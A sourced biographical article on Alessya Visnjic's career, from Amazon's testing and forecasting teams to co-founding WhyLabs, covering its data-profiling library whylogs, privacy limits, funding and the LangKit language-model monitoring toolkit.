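# Alessya Visnjic: her career from Amazon's machine learning tools to WhyLabs and Apple

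## Education and work at Amazon, 2008 to 2017

Alessya Visnjic is an engineer who worked on machine learning tools at Amazon, co-founded the Seattle software company WhyLabs and led it as chief executive, and moved to Apple with her co-founders in 2025. The fullest source on her early career is her interview with James Le for his podcast Datacast, recorded in August 2021. She was running WhyLabs by then, and she described her Amazon years partly to explain why she had started it. Some pages list her under the surname Labzhinova, including TWIML's podcast guest page, *Alessya Labzhinova*. Founder Lodge's *WhyLabs raises 10000000 Series A* (2021) gives both surnames together.

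### Schooling and first degree

Visnjic went to school in Kazakhstan, where her parents placed her in a specialized mathematics school from the fifth grade. She became interested in programming there. She moved to Washington State during high school and found the standard mathematics classes easy and dull because she had already covered much of the material. A teacher suggested that she take classes at the local community college, and she set out to complete its entire mathematics curriculum before finishing high school. She told Datacast that this was probably one of the most formative decisions she made.

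Visnjic studied applied mathematics at the University of Washington and took many computer science classes. She could not decide between the two fields. She loved mathematics and thought she might contribute to it, but engineering offered a job. She graduated in 2008, in the middle of an economic crisis, and chose engineering, joining Amazon straight from university at the age of 20. She later took a second degree at the University of Washington, in entrepreneurship.

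Visnjic singles out two courses. One was about programming languages in general. Students learned how code is compiled (translated into machine instructions before it runs) or interpreted (carried out as it is read), how to measure where a program spends its time, and what good style looks like. Visnjic concluded that an engineer who knows the patterns languages share can pick up a new one quickly, though she still recommends learning a few in depth.

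The other course was climate modeling, in which students described climate phenomena mathematically and built models to predict their effects. She says she fell in love with predictive modeling there, and that machine learning is ultimately predictive modeling. The two fields are more alike in purpose than in method. A climate modeler writes down much of the physics in advance, whereas a machine learning system estimates the relation between inputs and outcomes from past examples. Because the estimate is based only on those examples, it can go wrong when new data stop resembling them, a problem she worked on for much of her later career.

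### Testing and page speed, 2008 to 2013

Visnjic started at Amazon in quality assurance and operations, not machine learning, while the company was rebuilding how it released software. Engineers put new code on the retail website every week or every month, and the company wanted them to do it daily. Daily releases are now routine for most software teams, but in 2008 the tools for them barely existed, and the size of Amazon's website made the change harder.

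Checking the code was a large part of the delay. Visnjic helped build tools that automatically tested new code for how the pages behaved and how fast they ran. By her account, this shortened the checking from days or weeks to hours.

She also worked on page speed. She recalls that some Amazon pages then took more than a minute to load. Her team added code to time each component of a page separately. When a component began to load more slowly, the engineers traced the slowdown to a particular change in the code or configuration, then reversed or fixed that change.

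This is ordinary monitoring, in which engineers choose some measurements of a system, watch them, and raise an alert when they change. It works well for page speed because the measurement is available immediately and is easy to interpret. Visnjic also concludes from this period that every line of code in a live service can spoil something for a customer, and she connects this with two of Amazon's stated principles, customer obsession and operational excellence. The figures for these years are her own recollection, thirteen years after she started.

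### The Berlin machine learning center, from 2013

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved impressive results in image recognition, and large companies began to gather their machine learning staff into dedicated groups. Visnjic met Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, who was setting up a research and development center in Berlin intended to serve the whole company. She moved there in the summer of 2013 and became one of the team's first members and its only technical program manager. Her job was to connect the researchers with the business units that might use their work.

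The outline of this story is well supported. In *Ralf Herbrich*, a short professional biography, Herbrich writes that he worked at Amazon from 2013 to 2020 and moved from Seattle to Berlin in August 2013, close to when Visnjic moved. He was at Facebook until November 2012, so they probably met at Amazon early in 2013. In an undated recruiting post, Jeff Barr of AWS (Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business) announced that Amazon was building a European machine learning team in Berlin. Its work would include machine learning platforms for the cloud and help for existing machine learning applications across Amazon, which is close to the company-wide role that Visnjic describes.

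Amazon also gives 2013 as the founding year of its Berlin Development Center on a recruitment page, *Berlin, Germany*, and another version of the page dates the first technology teams there to May of that year. In an interview for SwissCognitive's *How Intelligent Is Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Herbrich said that Amazon had done research and development in Germany only since 2013, with machine learning in Berlin and speech recognition in Aachen.

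Amazon opened a machine learning center in Berlin in 2013 as part of Core Machine Learning, a wider group led by Herbrich. The evidence for Visnjic's own role there comes from Visnjic herself. Her speaker biography at MLconf, a machine learning conference, describes her as a founding member of the center, but speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so it adds little to the evidence from the interview.

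### The forecasting platform and the pager

Visnjic told Datacast that in this period she launched a forecasting platform covering a quarter of Amazon's global retail business and was on call for it. Her pager woke her when a forecast went wrong, and she spent evenings, weekends and the occasional holiday looking for causes. In a September 2020 Business Wire press release, *WhyLabs Spins Out of the Allen Institute for AI*, she called these episodes "model meltdowns".

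A demand forecast can be a reason to wake an engineer because no one reads each forecast before it takes effect, and a bad one can lead to a bad order overnight. *Forecasting at Amazon* (Januschowski, 2017), a set of slides from the Berlin team, describes two kinds of forecasting. For a strategic question, such as total retail demand over the coming years, many economists study a few series of numbers and look closely at each result. For individual products, each scientist is responsible for millions of series, and the system runs at least once a day with little human intervention. The product forecasts feed decisions on how many units to order and when to mark products down. The models behind them are in production, which means that a live service uses their predictions, as opposed to models that a researcher is still developing.

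Januschowski's slides also show how such a forecast can fail even when all the software works. In their example, an item was out of stock for part of its sales history, so its recorded sales on those days were zero. If the model counts these zeros as a lack of demand, its forecast drops to zero, far below what customers went on to buy. Treating those days as missing observations removes the bias and makes the forecast more uncertain for that period.

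Suppose a shop sells ten units of a product every day for twenty days, then runs out and sells none for ten days. An average over all thirty days gives about 6.7 units a day, and a method that gives most weight to recent days gives a figure near zero. Both treat the zeros as a lack of demand, when the shop had nothing to sell. An average over the twenty days with stock gives ten, which is right if customers have not changed their habits. In the first two cases, the program still reads the correct file, does the arithmetic correctly and finishes on time with no error message, and a test of the code would pass.

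To catch it, someone has to compare the forecast with ground truth, meaning the real outcome, which often comes late. Chip Huyen's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) gives examples from recommendation systems. When a website suggests accounts to follow, it takes only seconds to see whether the user clicks. For long articles or videos, it takes minutes or hours, and in extreme cases days or weeks. A forecast of next month's sales can't be fully checked until that month ends.

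The missing stock is a worse problem because nobody records the purchases that customers would have made. If the ordering system follows the forecast of zero and buys nothing, the shelf stays empty, sales stay at zero, and the forecast appears perfectly accurate.

Data drift, a change over time in the statistical properties of the data a model receives, can occur even when everyone reads the data correctly. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* mentions the jump in sales of Michelle Obama's memoir during a publicity tour with Oprah Winfrey, and the run on sweatsuits in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Data from earlier years contained few similar examples for a model to learn from. Visnjic remembers holidays as a bad time for machine learning applications, especially those that depend on consumer behavior. She also attributes problems to faults in the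 upstream software that prepares a model's inputs, which can pass along bad data without stopping anything.

Since the true outcome is late or missing, engineers who monitor a model in production have to watch other things, mainly the input data and the predictions. In the example of the empty shelf, they could track the share of days with no sales for each product and set an alert for a sudden rise. The alert would not prove the forecast wrong, because winter jackets also stop selling in April, and a forecast near zero may then be right. But an engineer would know where to look before the next order went out, even though the program never crashed. Visnjic had used the same method on web pages, but here the measurement needs interpreting.

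Januschowski's slide illustrates a modeling choice and shows that Visnjic's colleagues in Berlin were working on errors of this type. Visnjic does not connect her night calls with this particular fault.

The slides support her account of the platform insofar as they confirm that the Berlin group built forecasting systems and that retail products were among their uses. In one test on 500,000 weekly sales series for clothing and similar goods in the United States, a new model improved accuracy by 15% on average over the group's previous one. *A Flexible Forecasting Stack* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a large system that the team designed in 2016 and 2017 to replace a collection of ad hoc solutions. The team put experiments and live forecasts into a single system because the code for the two tends to drift apart when it is kept separately. The paper also lists data whose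 statistical behavior changes over time among the main difficulties of forecasting.

Visnjic gives no name or launch date for her platform, which may have been this system or one of the earlier solutions it replaced. Her figure of a quarter of global retail is even less clear, since she does not say whether she means products, sales or countries. Amazon Science's history credits the company's forecasting progress to a different group, the supply chain organization, and mentions neither Berlin nor Visnjic. According to that history, Amazon used textbook statistical methods in 2008, then a patchwork of special components for cases such as seasonal goods and price changes, and only later a single model for most products. Two groups could well have worked on retail demand at the same time, and a company history written around one would naturally leave out the other. But the platform's size and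 her part in launching it rest on her own account.

### The first AWS machine learning service

Visnjic also says that she worked on the first machine learning service that AWS sold to outside customers. This was evidently Amazon Machine Learning, which Amazon announced in April 2015. In its launch post, *Amazon Machine Learning*, AWS said that businesses could now collect large amounts of data cheaply, but to learn anything from it they had to find scarce specialists and hope that their computers and tools were adequate. The service offered ready-made algorithms and step-by-step guides so that ordinary software developers could build models to detect fraud, forecast demand or predict clicks.

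Amazon's own teams had the same need. Its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, wrote in *Expanding the Cloud* (2015), on his blog All Things Distributed, that hundreds of Amazon teams were using machine learning and that the service would help them bring their work into production faster.

Visnjic recalls that AWS retired the service fairly quickly and replaced it with SageMaker, a broader platform for building and running models. But an archived AWS page from January 2017, *Machine Learning*, still promotes the service with customers and partners, 21 months after its launch. The Berlin group's link to SageMaker is firmer, as Januschowski and colleagues write that they helped conceive it. Visnjic says only that she was a part of the earlier service, so her role in it is unclear.

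### The internal platform, from 2015

In 2015 Visnjic began the job that mattered most for her later career. Core Machine Learning then had six sub-teams in different parts of the world, each with its own way of building models and putting them into use. Visnjic and her colleagues, including her future co-founders Sam Gracie and Andy Dang, saw that the teams kept solving the same problems. They decided to build a machine learning platform, a set of shared tools that teams across a company use to get data and to build, deploy and track models.

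A scientist who wants to forecast sales has to find the right data, get permission to use them, train a model, and record which data and settings produced it so that a colleague can repeat the work. The model then has to go into a live service, and someone has to keep checking it and its data for problems. Each team at Core Machine Learning had put together and maintained its own handful of tools for these steps. A platform lets one group build and maintain the tools for all the teams.

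The group began by surveying everyone involved about their common patterns and worst difficulties. Visnjic expected the scientists to welcome the resulting platform and was surprised when they resisted it. They did not want to give up their homemade tools, even though maintaining them sounds painful. Using the platform meant changing how they worked every day, and in her experience they needed a large and immediate incentive to do that, not just a demonstration that the new way was easy.

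Easier access to data gave scientists a reason to adopt the platform. Amazon kept its data in many places, including Oracle databases that were awkward to reach, and the more sensitive categories, which Visnjic calls "red" and "orange" data, required permissions that were hard to get. Teams asked for simplified access more than any other feature. Once the platform provided it, scientists could reach some sources much faster, and they began to switch. Visnjic then found it easier to persuade them to use the platform's other features.

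The story is plausible as organizational history. Teams could write their own tools for training models, and usually already had, so the platform had little to offer there. Getting permission from another department was a problem they could not solve by writing their own software.

There is less outside evidence for this platform than for Berlin or for the forecasting systems. Vogels's remark about hundreds of teams makes the duplication plausible. Januschowski's slides from 2017 show a forecasting system with a library of reusable inputs, connections to data sources, shared notebooks and a tracker for experiments, which are much the same parts that Visnjic lists. The slides also list integration with Amazon's existing machine learning infrastructure as a requirement, so some such infrastructure existed by then, but they do not show whether it was hers. Visnjic calls her platform the first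 internal machine learning platform at Amazon and says that it served all of the company's scientists. That broader claim needs more support, because the details she gives concern the six sub-teams of a single organization and she does not say how many people used the platform.

### Eight years or nine

Sources differ on how long Visnjic worked at Amazon. Her MLconf biography, the introduction to her Datacast interview and the speaker's note for a 2022 talk, Stitch Fix's *Large Scale Data & ML Monitoring with whylogs*, all give nine years. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in 2020 that she had spent eight years there and left in 2017. She joined in 2008, the year she graduated, but without the months she started and left, either figure could be right. The difference between the years is nine, while a start late in 2008 and a departure early in 2017 would make a little over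 eight years.

GeekWire and the MLconf biography are more misleading about what Visnjic did at Amazon than about how long she worked there. GeekWire describes eight years working on Amazon's machine learning infrastructure, and the MLconf biography describes nine years leading machine learning adoption and tooling. In the Datacast interview, however, she said she spent roughly the first five years on software testing and page speed. Her machine learning work at Amazon began when she moved to Berlin in the summer of 2013 and lasted about four years. She spent at most the last two or so of those years on the internal platform.

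## From Amazon to the founding of WhyLabs, 2017 to 2020

Visnjic left Amazon in 2017 and started WhyLabs in 2019. In between, she took a business degree, spent time at a startup studio and worked for about a year at a research institute, where she settled on the product. In Datacast's 2021 interview, *Observable, Robust, and Responsible AI with Alessya Visnjic*, she said the project began as engineering and only later became a business. She wanted to learn how other organizations ran models in production and to make a more general version of the tools she had built at Amazon. She thought most companies would soon face the problems Amazon had already faced, but would lack the resources to build such tools themselves.

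In 2020 she gave GeekWire a more purposeful version, saying that she had left Amazon "with a vision to enable every enterprise to operate AI reliably". She was launching a company that week, which gave her a reason to make the path sound direct. In both versions she left with the same problem in mind, but they differ on how soon she meant to build a business around it.

### A degree and a startup studio

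Visnjic's second degree was a Master of Science in Entrepreneurship from the University of Washington. *Big wig* (Sudermann, 2020), an article in the university's magazine, describes it as a yearlong program for students who want to launch their startups. The first class enrolled in 2017, so Visnjic is unlikely to have finished before 2018. A member of that class told Sudermann that most of her classmates wanted to be technology entrepreneurs.

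Visnjic says the program taught her networking and negotiation. She had thought negotiation meant getting her own way, and was surprised to learn techniques for making sure the other side also leaves happy. She told Datacast she used them every day with customers, recruits and investors.

She also spent time at Madrona Venture Labs, the startup studio of the Seattle venture capital firm Madrona Venture Group. A studio's own staff think up companies and do much of the early work of building them. In return, studios commonly keep 30% or more of each company, according to GeekWire's *Inside the AI2 Incubator*. What she worked on there and how long she stayed are not on record.

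### The residence at AI2

Visnjic then went to the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a Seattle research institute created by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. AI2 has a startup incubator, where entrepreneurs in residence get several months, a place to work and expert colleagues while they look for a company worth starting. They have to supply the idea and build the company themselves, unlike at a startup studio.

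In 2022, according to GeekWire, founders stayed at the incubator for 6 to 18 months and could take up to $10,000 a month to live on or to test an idea. The money was an advance on an investment that would later turn into shares. AI2 typically received 9% of the company, whereas a startup studio might take 30% or more. Visnjic arrived several years earlier, before the incubator raised its first $10 million fund in 2020, so her terms may have been different.

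The incubator at first encouraged entrepreneurs and AI2 researchers to explore ideas together, and some entrepreneurs expected the researchers to help them find one. Visnjic said she knew from the start that this wasn't the researchers' job. She instead asked them what was technically possible in the ideas she already had. She also valued the incubator's help with hiring, because its staff would join her interviews and assess technical candidates.

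WhyLabs is an AI2 spin-out in a fairly loose sense. A spin-out is a company formed from work begun inside another institution, but none of the accounts of WhyLabs traces its product to AI2 research. Visnjic came from outside AI2 with a problem she had encountered at Amazon, whereas the founders of Xnor.ai, another AI2 spin-out, were AI2 employees who set out to sell their own research.

Sources disagree about her title. Datacast and VentureBeat's *Alessya Visnjic, WhyLabs* both print a biography that calls her CTO-in-residence (chief technology officer in residence), tasked with judging the commercial potential of new AI research. The wording is so similar that both versions probably come from one text supplied by Visnjic or her company. GeekWire called her an entrepreneur-in-residence in 2020 and used the same title for another founder at the incubator in a later article. No statement from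 AI2 settles the matter. She both assessed technology and prepared her own company that year, so either title would fit.

She told Datacast that it was the most fun job she could have dreamed of and consisted mainly of talking to people and building prototypes. Several were tools for people who work on machine learning:

- Explainability tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction
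- Bias and fairness tools, which compare a model's results for different groups of people
- Unit tests, which check one small part of a system at a time
- Error analysis, which looks for the kinds of case a model gets wrong
- Monitoring tools for models in production

She asked whether practitioners found each prototype useful and whether it could become its own category of software. Explainability, for example, might be a product that companies would buy separately, or just a feature of a larger one.

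She also tried out ideas for quite different businesses, including hearing aids that remove noise with deep learning, software that predicts when commercial buildings need maintenance, and demand forecasting, her old field. She was judging whether each technique was ready to sell, which can be a harder test than a laboratory demonstration. A hearing aid, for example, has to remove noise on a tiny battery with almost no delay. She has not published results from any of the prototypes, so the evidence for this work is her own description.

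### Rsqrd AI

Visnjic met many data scientists for coffee during this period, and they kept telling her they had no community. Their teams were small, and they rarely met people at other companies with the same problems. She began bringing them together, at first on the roof of the AI2 building, with speakers from the University of Washington and visitors to Seattle. The group became Rsqrd AI, short for Robust and Responsible AI. Her profile in Founder Lodge's *WhyLabs* dates its founding to 2019 and mentions monthly events.

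Her plan for a good meeting was a talk and questions, followed by an hour for people to get to know one another. She limited membership to engineers and data scientists who worked on machine learning inside companies, because they had enough in common to choose useful topics.

WhyLabs' *Opening Remarks With Alessya Visnjic* reports that the community grew from 200 to more than 600 members in the first year, and to over 1,600 by the time of its first summit, which had an audience of nearly 900. These are the company's own figures, and they may count anyone who signed up as a member. GeekWire reported that Visnjic learned about AI engineers' most pressing problems through the community, and that this "ultimately crystallized the idea for WhyLabs". Members might also later use or recommend monitoring software, so the community was commercially useful to her, whatever its original purpose.

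The number of people she consulted is uncertain. In a September 2020 press release on Business Wire, she cited practitioners "from hundreds of enterprises". A year later she told Datacast that "we" had talked to over 150 data science teams, a count that may include conversations her co-founders held after the company began. The later figure is probably more reliable because it is smaller and more specific.

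### From many tools to one

The practitioners' stories resembled her own nights on call at Amazon. She noticed that in many of them people were trying to find out why something had gone wrong, such as why the model was not making the predictions they expected, or why customers were having a different experience from the one the team had planned.

Visnjic connected this question with two of the possible tools, monitoring and observability. Engineers use monitoring to detect that something has changed. Observability, which includes monitoring, is the property of a system that lets people work out its state and health from its outputs. She decided that observability was the tool to build.

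An example from Andy Dang, one of her co-founders, helps explain the choice. In SE Radio's *Andy Dang on AI / ML Observability* (2022), he described a model that uses the value of each purchase. Suppose it looks for fraud and most purchases are between $1 and $100. Then another department starts recording the values in cents, and the same purchases arrive as numbers between 100 and 10,000. The model treats ordinary shoppers as very big spenders and may start rejecting them.

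The other tools would help less here. Unit tests would still pass, as they would for the out-of-stock product in the Berlin team's slides. An explainability tool might correctly show that the purchase value led to a rejection, but the engineer would still not know that the unit had changed. Error analysis is not possible until the ground truth is available. But a daily record of the incoming values would show a hundredfold rise on a particular day, and the engineer could ask what had changed upstream. Visnjic has not explained in detail why she dropped the other prototypes, so this is only a likely reason.

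Dang also told SE Radio that the founders had surveyed practitioners before they started WhyLabs and found that 70% of machine learning failures in production involved data. If so, a tool that monitored the data could help with most failures. The figure is hard to use, though, because he didn't say how many people they surveyed or how they counted failures. The category is also wide. He counts the switch from dollars to cents as a data failure, but someone else could call it a mistake in the software that prepares the data, or poor communication between two departments.

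It is also unclear how far the interviews led Visnjic to the idea rather than confirming one she already had. Madrona, the lead investor, recalls in *Welcome WhyLabs* that even in the early phase she "kept coming back" to her experience on call at Amazon. Someone with that history would naturally pay attention when a stranger complained of the same thing. Still, the demand was real enough to attract other startups. VentureBeat's *ML observability platform WhyLabs raises $10M*, from 2021, names five others competing in this or neighboring markets.

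Visnjic also learned from the conversations that data scientists at other companies wanted better tools but did not know how to get them approved, which she was less likely to have learned at Amazon. Models often run on a company's most confidential data, and any outside product that handles those data has to pass a long review. She concluded that a monitoring tool should leave the raw data where they were, and this became a basic requirement for the product.

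### Four founders or three

Once she had some ideas for a solution, Visnjic went back to Sam Gracie and Andy Dang, who had built the internal platform with her at Amazon. She became chief executive of the new company. The *WhyLabs* page of AI Fund, an investor, lists Gracie as chief product officer and Dang as chief technology officer, although other sources often list Dang as head of engineering.

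Gracie had spent seven years at Amazon, most recently as a principal user experience designer in the machine learning group. That experience suited a product that has to show engineers, and often their less technical colleagues, what a model is doing. Dang had been at Amazon for about five years. According to his Sessionize speaker biography, *Andy Dang*, he built large data pipelines for the advertising business before working on the internal platform and the first versions of SageMaker, and he has a master's degree in computer science from the Tokyo Institute of Technology.

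The fourth founder, Maria Karaivanova, had a business background. She joined the internet security company Cloudflare before it had any revenue and became its head of business development. She then spent three and a half years as a principal at Madrona, where she met Visnjic through Jacob Colker of the AI2 incubator. She was chief operating officer at WhyLabs.

Some accounts name only three founders because Karaivanova joined the company later, with the title of co-founder. According to Madrona, she worked with Visnjic's team before they incorporated, helping them refine the idea, test it with possible customers and find other investors. She led Madrona's investment and represented the firm on the WhyLabs board before leaving to join the company.

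Sources differ on whether WhyLabs had three founders or four. In the Datacast interview, Visnjic describes approaching Gracie and Dang, then moves straight to the start of WhyLabs. BigDATAwire's *WhyLabs Goes In Search of AI Observability* (2022) mentions Dang "along with his two co-founders" in a sentence about their earlier work at AWS. The 2020 press release lists the three Amazon colleagues "together with" Karaivanova, and according to VentureBeat, all four founded the company in 2019. Both counts have some basis, since the three colleagues started WhyLabs as its own staff and Karaivanova helped from the investor's side before joining them.

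TWIML lists Visnjic as Alessya Labzhinova of WhyLabs for a forum on model explainability, so a search for "Alessya Visnjic" can miss some records of her from these years.

### The public launch in September 2020

WhyLabs did not announce itself publicly until September 23, 2020, when it had existed for at least eight months. Some of its investors had also been involved for months. According to Defy's *Alessya Visnjic*, the firm's partnership with her dates to February 2020, and Madrona introduced them.

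At the launch, the company announced $4 million in seed funding led by Madrona, with Defy Partners, Ascend VC and Bezos Expeditions, which invests for Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Madrona's announcement also lists AI2 as an investor, but in the press release AI2 appears only as the place where the company began. The difference may be due to the stake AI2 usually takes in companies from its incubator.

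GeekWire reported that WhyLabs had ten staff and was aiming at mid-sized companies in industries such as online retail, logistics, insurance and telecommunications. Visnjic compared the product to Datadog, which monitors ordinary cloud software. She said her biggest competitor was the manual work companies already did when a model failed.

The Seattle online retailer Zulily was WhyLabs's early design partner, a customer that tries a product during development. Zulily used machine learning for forecasting and personalization, so its problems were close to those Visnjic had known at Amazon. Olly Downs, the Zulily vice president in charge of machine learning, called the monitoring "practical and elegant" in the press release, but gave no figures for failures caught or time saved. The launch coverage offers little independent evidence of either. The release's press contact worked at Madrona,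 and Gottsegen (2020), in *WhyLabs Launches With $4M to Help People Use AI the Right Way*, took Visnjic's comments from the company's statement.

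## Leading WhyLabs: its products and growth, 2020 to 2024

After its public launch in September 2020, WhyLabs sold software to monitor models used for forecasts, recommendations and fraud checks. By April 2024 it also sold software that could block dangerous messages before they reached a chatbot. Visnjic was chief executive throughout, and most public information about the company's growth comes from her or from its announcements.

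### Observability and the platform

Visnjic had built the company around observability, the ability to work out a system's state and health from its outputs. Monitoring is the part that raises alerts, for example when a fraud model starts rejecting twice as many purchases as it did last week. Observability also lets engineers investigate which shoppers the model is rejecting, when this began and which input changed, even if nobody anticipated those questions.

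Visnjic told Datacast that machine learning systems lack observability partly because the ground truth comes late, and partly because the systems are complex, with many processes running on different machines. In her view, observability also has to serve people who are not engineers. A model takes over decisions that specialists used to make, and only those specialists may know whether a change in its behavior makes sense. If a lending model starts rejecting more applicants from one town, a loan officer might know that a large employer there has just closed.

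The platform she described worked in five steps:

1. Software running beside the model summarizes the inputs it receives and the predictions it makes, in batches or hour by hour. If the real outcomes are available, it summarizes the model's performance too.
2. A database stores the summaries, so that an engineer can look up how the values of one input were spread last week, or whether the model made as many predictions this hour as in the hour before.
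3. The platform compares the summaries over time and looks for anomalies.
4. It shows any anomalies on a dashboard and notifies the people responsible.
5. Those people use the stored summaries to trace the cause and fix it.

Her co-founder Andy Dang told SE Radio about a customer that had trained a model on five-digit zip codes. An outside data provider then started sending the longer form with a hyphen, which the model had never seen, and it stopped working properly. The customer found the fault by monitoring the distribution of the inputs.

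Drift checks are slower than checks on ordinary software. Dang said that most customers compare a day of data at a time, because ten predictions are too few to show that anything has changed. Some prefer a week, since Monday's data can differ from Tuesday's even when nothing is wrong.

### Data profiles and whylogs

WhyLabs makes these summaries, called data profiles, with whylogs, a library it released as open source in September 2020. Visnjic took the idea from ordinary software, where engineers read logs to find out what happened earlier. Machine learning teams usually had no such log of their data, so to see what a model's inputs had looked like the day before, they had to rerun the system or pull a large amount of data out of storage. With whylogs, they could keep a record by adding roughly one line of code.

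For each column of a table, a profile holds the number of rows and missing values, the data types, the estimated number of distinct values, and the most frequent values. For numbers, it also holds the minimum, maximum, mean and an approximate distribution. Dang said that terabytes of data shrink to hundreds of megabytes. According to the benchmarks that accompany its code, WhyLabs' *whylogs* profiled 290 million rows in 2.7 minutes on 16 machines, for about 22 cents.

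Engineers can also merge profiles. A large company may process its data on many machines and never have all of it in one place, so each machine makes its own profile and the platform combines them. Suppose one hour has 1,000 rows with a mean of 3 and the next has 3,000 rows with a mean of 5. The totals are 3,000 and 15,000, so the merged mean is 18,000 divided by 4,000 rows, or 4.5. A plain average of the two means would give 4, which is wrong because the second hour has three times as many rows.

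Medians can't be combined in this way. If one hour has the values 1, 2 and 3 and the next has 4, 10 and 11, their medians are 2 and 10, and the overall median is 3.5. If the first hour instead has 1, 2 and 9 and the next has 9, 10 and 11, their medians are still 2 and 10, but the overall median is 9. No formula could recover the overall median from the hourly medians and row counts, because these are the same in both cases.

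To get around this, whylogs stores a KLL sketch, a small selection of the values that shows roughly how all of them are spread. The whylogs source code on Code Climate, a code review service, lists one for each numerical column, along with the mean and a figure for calculating the variance. The sketch collects values until a small store is full, then sorts them, keeps every second one and counts each kept value twice. When the kept values fill a second store, the process repeats and each then counts four times, and so on. To estimate the median, the program sorts the remaining values and finds the point with half the total count on either side. It merges two sketches by pooling values that carry the same count and thinning them again.

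WhyLabs used an existing method. Dang said that whylogs uses Apache DataSketches, an open-source library that Yahoo built to analyze billions of web records a day. Google Cloud also recommends KLL sketches to its database customers for estimating medians.

WhyLabs' *Merging Profiles* shows the difference between exact and estimated figures using 945 shop transactions split into three unequal parts. The merged mean price, about 79.85, matches the mean of the full table to at least ten decimal places. The estimated median is 80.6 when the program adds the parts to one profile in turn, and 81.2 when it profiles each part separately and merges the results. An error of that size would rarely matter to someone looking for a sudden change.

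### Sending statistics instead of data

Data scientists had told Visnjic that they did not know how to get outside tools approved, and whylogs was her response to that problem. It runs where the customer's data already are, and only statistical profiles of the data go to WhyLabs. She told Datacast that customers could avoid the usual procurement "red tape" because the profiles contain no confidential or proprietary information.

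That last claim is too strong, because although the raw records stay with the customer, a profile can include real values copied from them. In WhyLabs' merging example, the lists of frequent items contain actual customer and transaction numbers. The minimum and maximum are also real values, so a profile of a payroll table would contain the highest salary, and colleagues might easily guess whose it is.

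WhyLabs' documentation is inconsistent about whether profiles contain sensitive information. *Data Privacy* says that they "do not contain sensitive information", but also that whylogs keeps 128 frequent items per column by default. *Data Privacy and Security* says that for a column of email addresses, the company would store the most frequent addresses. Customers can turn off that statistic, leave the column out, or hash or encrypt the values first.

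Estimating how many different values a column has can also reveal whose data it contains, even though the dashboard shows only a number. To merge two days of data without counting the same customer twice, the program has to keep some trace of whom it has already counted. Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin (2018) proved in *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* that a method cannot both stay accurate through any number of merges and give reasonable privacy.

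They then measured the leak in HyperLogLog, the most widely used method of this kind. For the 500 people whom a sketch of 1,000 exposes most, an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion that a given person is in the data can end up more than 83% certain, and one who starts at 1% can end up more than 31% certain. WhyLabs' *whylogs.core.statistics.hllsketch* documents a HyperLogLog component in an earlier version of whylogs, so the result applies to the library in principle. The risk depends on the settings, and the attacker must have access to the sketch. If a customer encrypts the identifiers with a key that WhyLabs does not have, WhyLabs' staff cannot test for a named person.

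Sending profiles still exposes far less data than sending the records themselves, so a security team could reasonably approve it sooner, though the team would have to check which columns the profiles cover. There is little evidence of how much time customers saved. Airspace, a logistics company, praised the "data privacy-friendly integration" in a WhyLabs press release but gave no figures.

### Faults that profiles miss

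According to its documentation, WhyLabs checks for drift one column at a time, comparing histograms and frequent items. If a fault shuffled the ages in a customer table, nearly every customer would have the wrong age, but the column's mean, median and histogram would be exactly the same. The platform might still detect the fault if the model's predictions changed as a result, or if an engineer had added a custom measurement that combined age with another column.

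Rare values are another weak point. Data Council's *Observability at the Long Tail*, a set of slides about whylogs, warns that a small error in rank can have a large effect at the extreme end of a distribution. If a sketch's rank is off by half a percentage point, the estimated price may change by a few cents near the median purchase, but near the top the same error could be the difference between $500 and $50,000. Errors of that size matter a great deal in fraud detection.

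Dang raised two problems of his own. A model that drifts slowly may look fine in any single week, and the company may notice only when its sales or costs suffer. Engineers can also get too many alerts. If a model has 5,000 inputs and 1% of them drift, an engineer gets 50 warnings and doesn't know which matter. Dang suggested starting with the inputs that most affect the predictions, or watching for a sudden rise in the number that drift.

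The importance of these gaps depends on how many failures start in the data. Visnjic wrote to VentureBeat in 2021 that most AI failures do, but gave no number. In the founders' survey, the share was 70%, but Dang did not describe the survey's method. WhyLabs said in November 2021 that it had talked to over 200 data science teams, but did not link that count to the survey. Even if the 70% figure is right, it includes data faults that a profile could miss, such as the shuffled ages.

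### An award and the Series A

On May 20, 2021, eight months after WhyLabs launched, Visnjic won Startup CEO of the Year at the GeekWire Awards, which cover technology companies in the Pacific Northwest. She was one of four finalists, and GeekWire said it would consider both community votes and the views of more than 20 judges. WhyLabs was a finalist for Startup of the Year in 2023.

In October 2021, WhyLabs opened AI Observatory, a version of its platform that anyone could sign up for and start using for free. On November 4, it announced a $10 million Series A co-led by Defy Partners and AI Fund, the investment firm of the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng. Madrona and Bezos Expeditions, which had backed the seed round, also took part. The round brought the company's total funding to $14 million. In the press release, Visnjic said WhyLabs was defining observability as "a process and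 a culture" as well as a set of tools.

GeekWire reported in 2025, citing the private investment data company PitchBook, that the round had valued WhyLabs at $37 million. If that figure includes the new money, the investors paid $10 million for about 27% of the company.

WhyLabs had 18 employees at the time, with small offices in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Novi Sad, Serbia. It told GeekWire that it aimed to double in size in 2022, and it claimed two dozen new client organizations since October. Visnjic told VentureBeat that whylogs had more than 100,000 downloads, but the number of users was probably much smaller, because automated systems often download a library again each time they test a program.

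### LangKit and the AWS agreement

With large language models, WhyLabs had a new kind of data to monitor. A chatbot conversation is text, without the numbers already present in a table of purchases. On June 14, 2023, the company released LangKit, an open-source toolkit that measures prompts and responses, according to SiliconANGLE's *WhyLabs releases open-source LangKit toolkit for monitoring large language models* (2023).

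LangKit gives each message a set of scores, and whylogs can then profile the scores like any other column. The documentation of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, lists several of them, including how easy the text is to read, whether it is hostile, and how closely the response relates to the prompt. Another score measures how similar a prompt is to known jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a model ignore its rules.

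In the announcement, which AIwire (2023) published, Visnjic said that the AI community's ability to evaluate these models was "increasingly challenged" and that WhyLabs had spent the past year working on the problem with advanced teams. She told VentureBeat that customers used LangKit to test changes to a model or its instructions. They kept a "golden set" of prompts that the model should answer well, and reran it after every small change. A bank could reword its chatbot's instructions, for instance, and immediately see whether the chatbot had started refusing ordinary questions about overdrafts.

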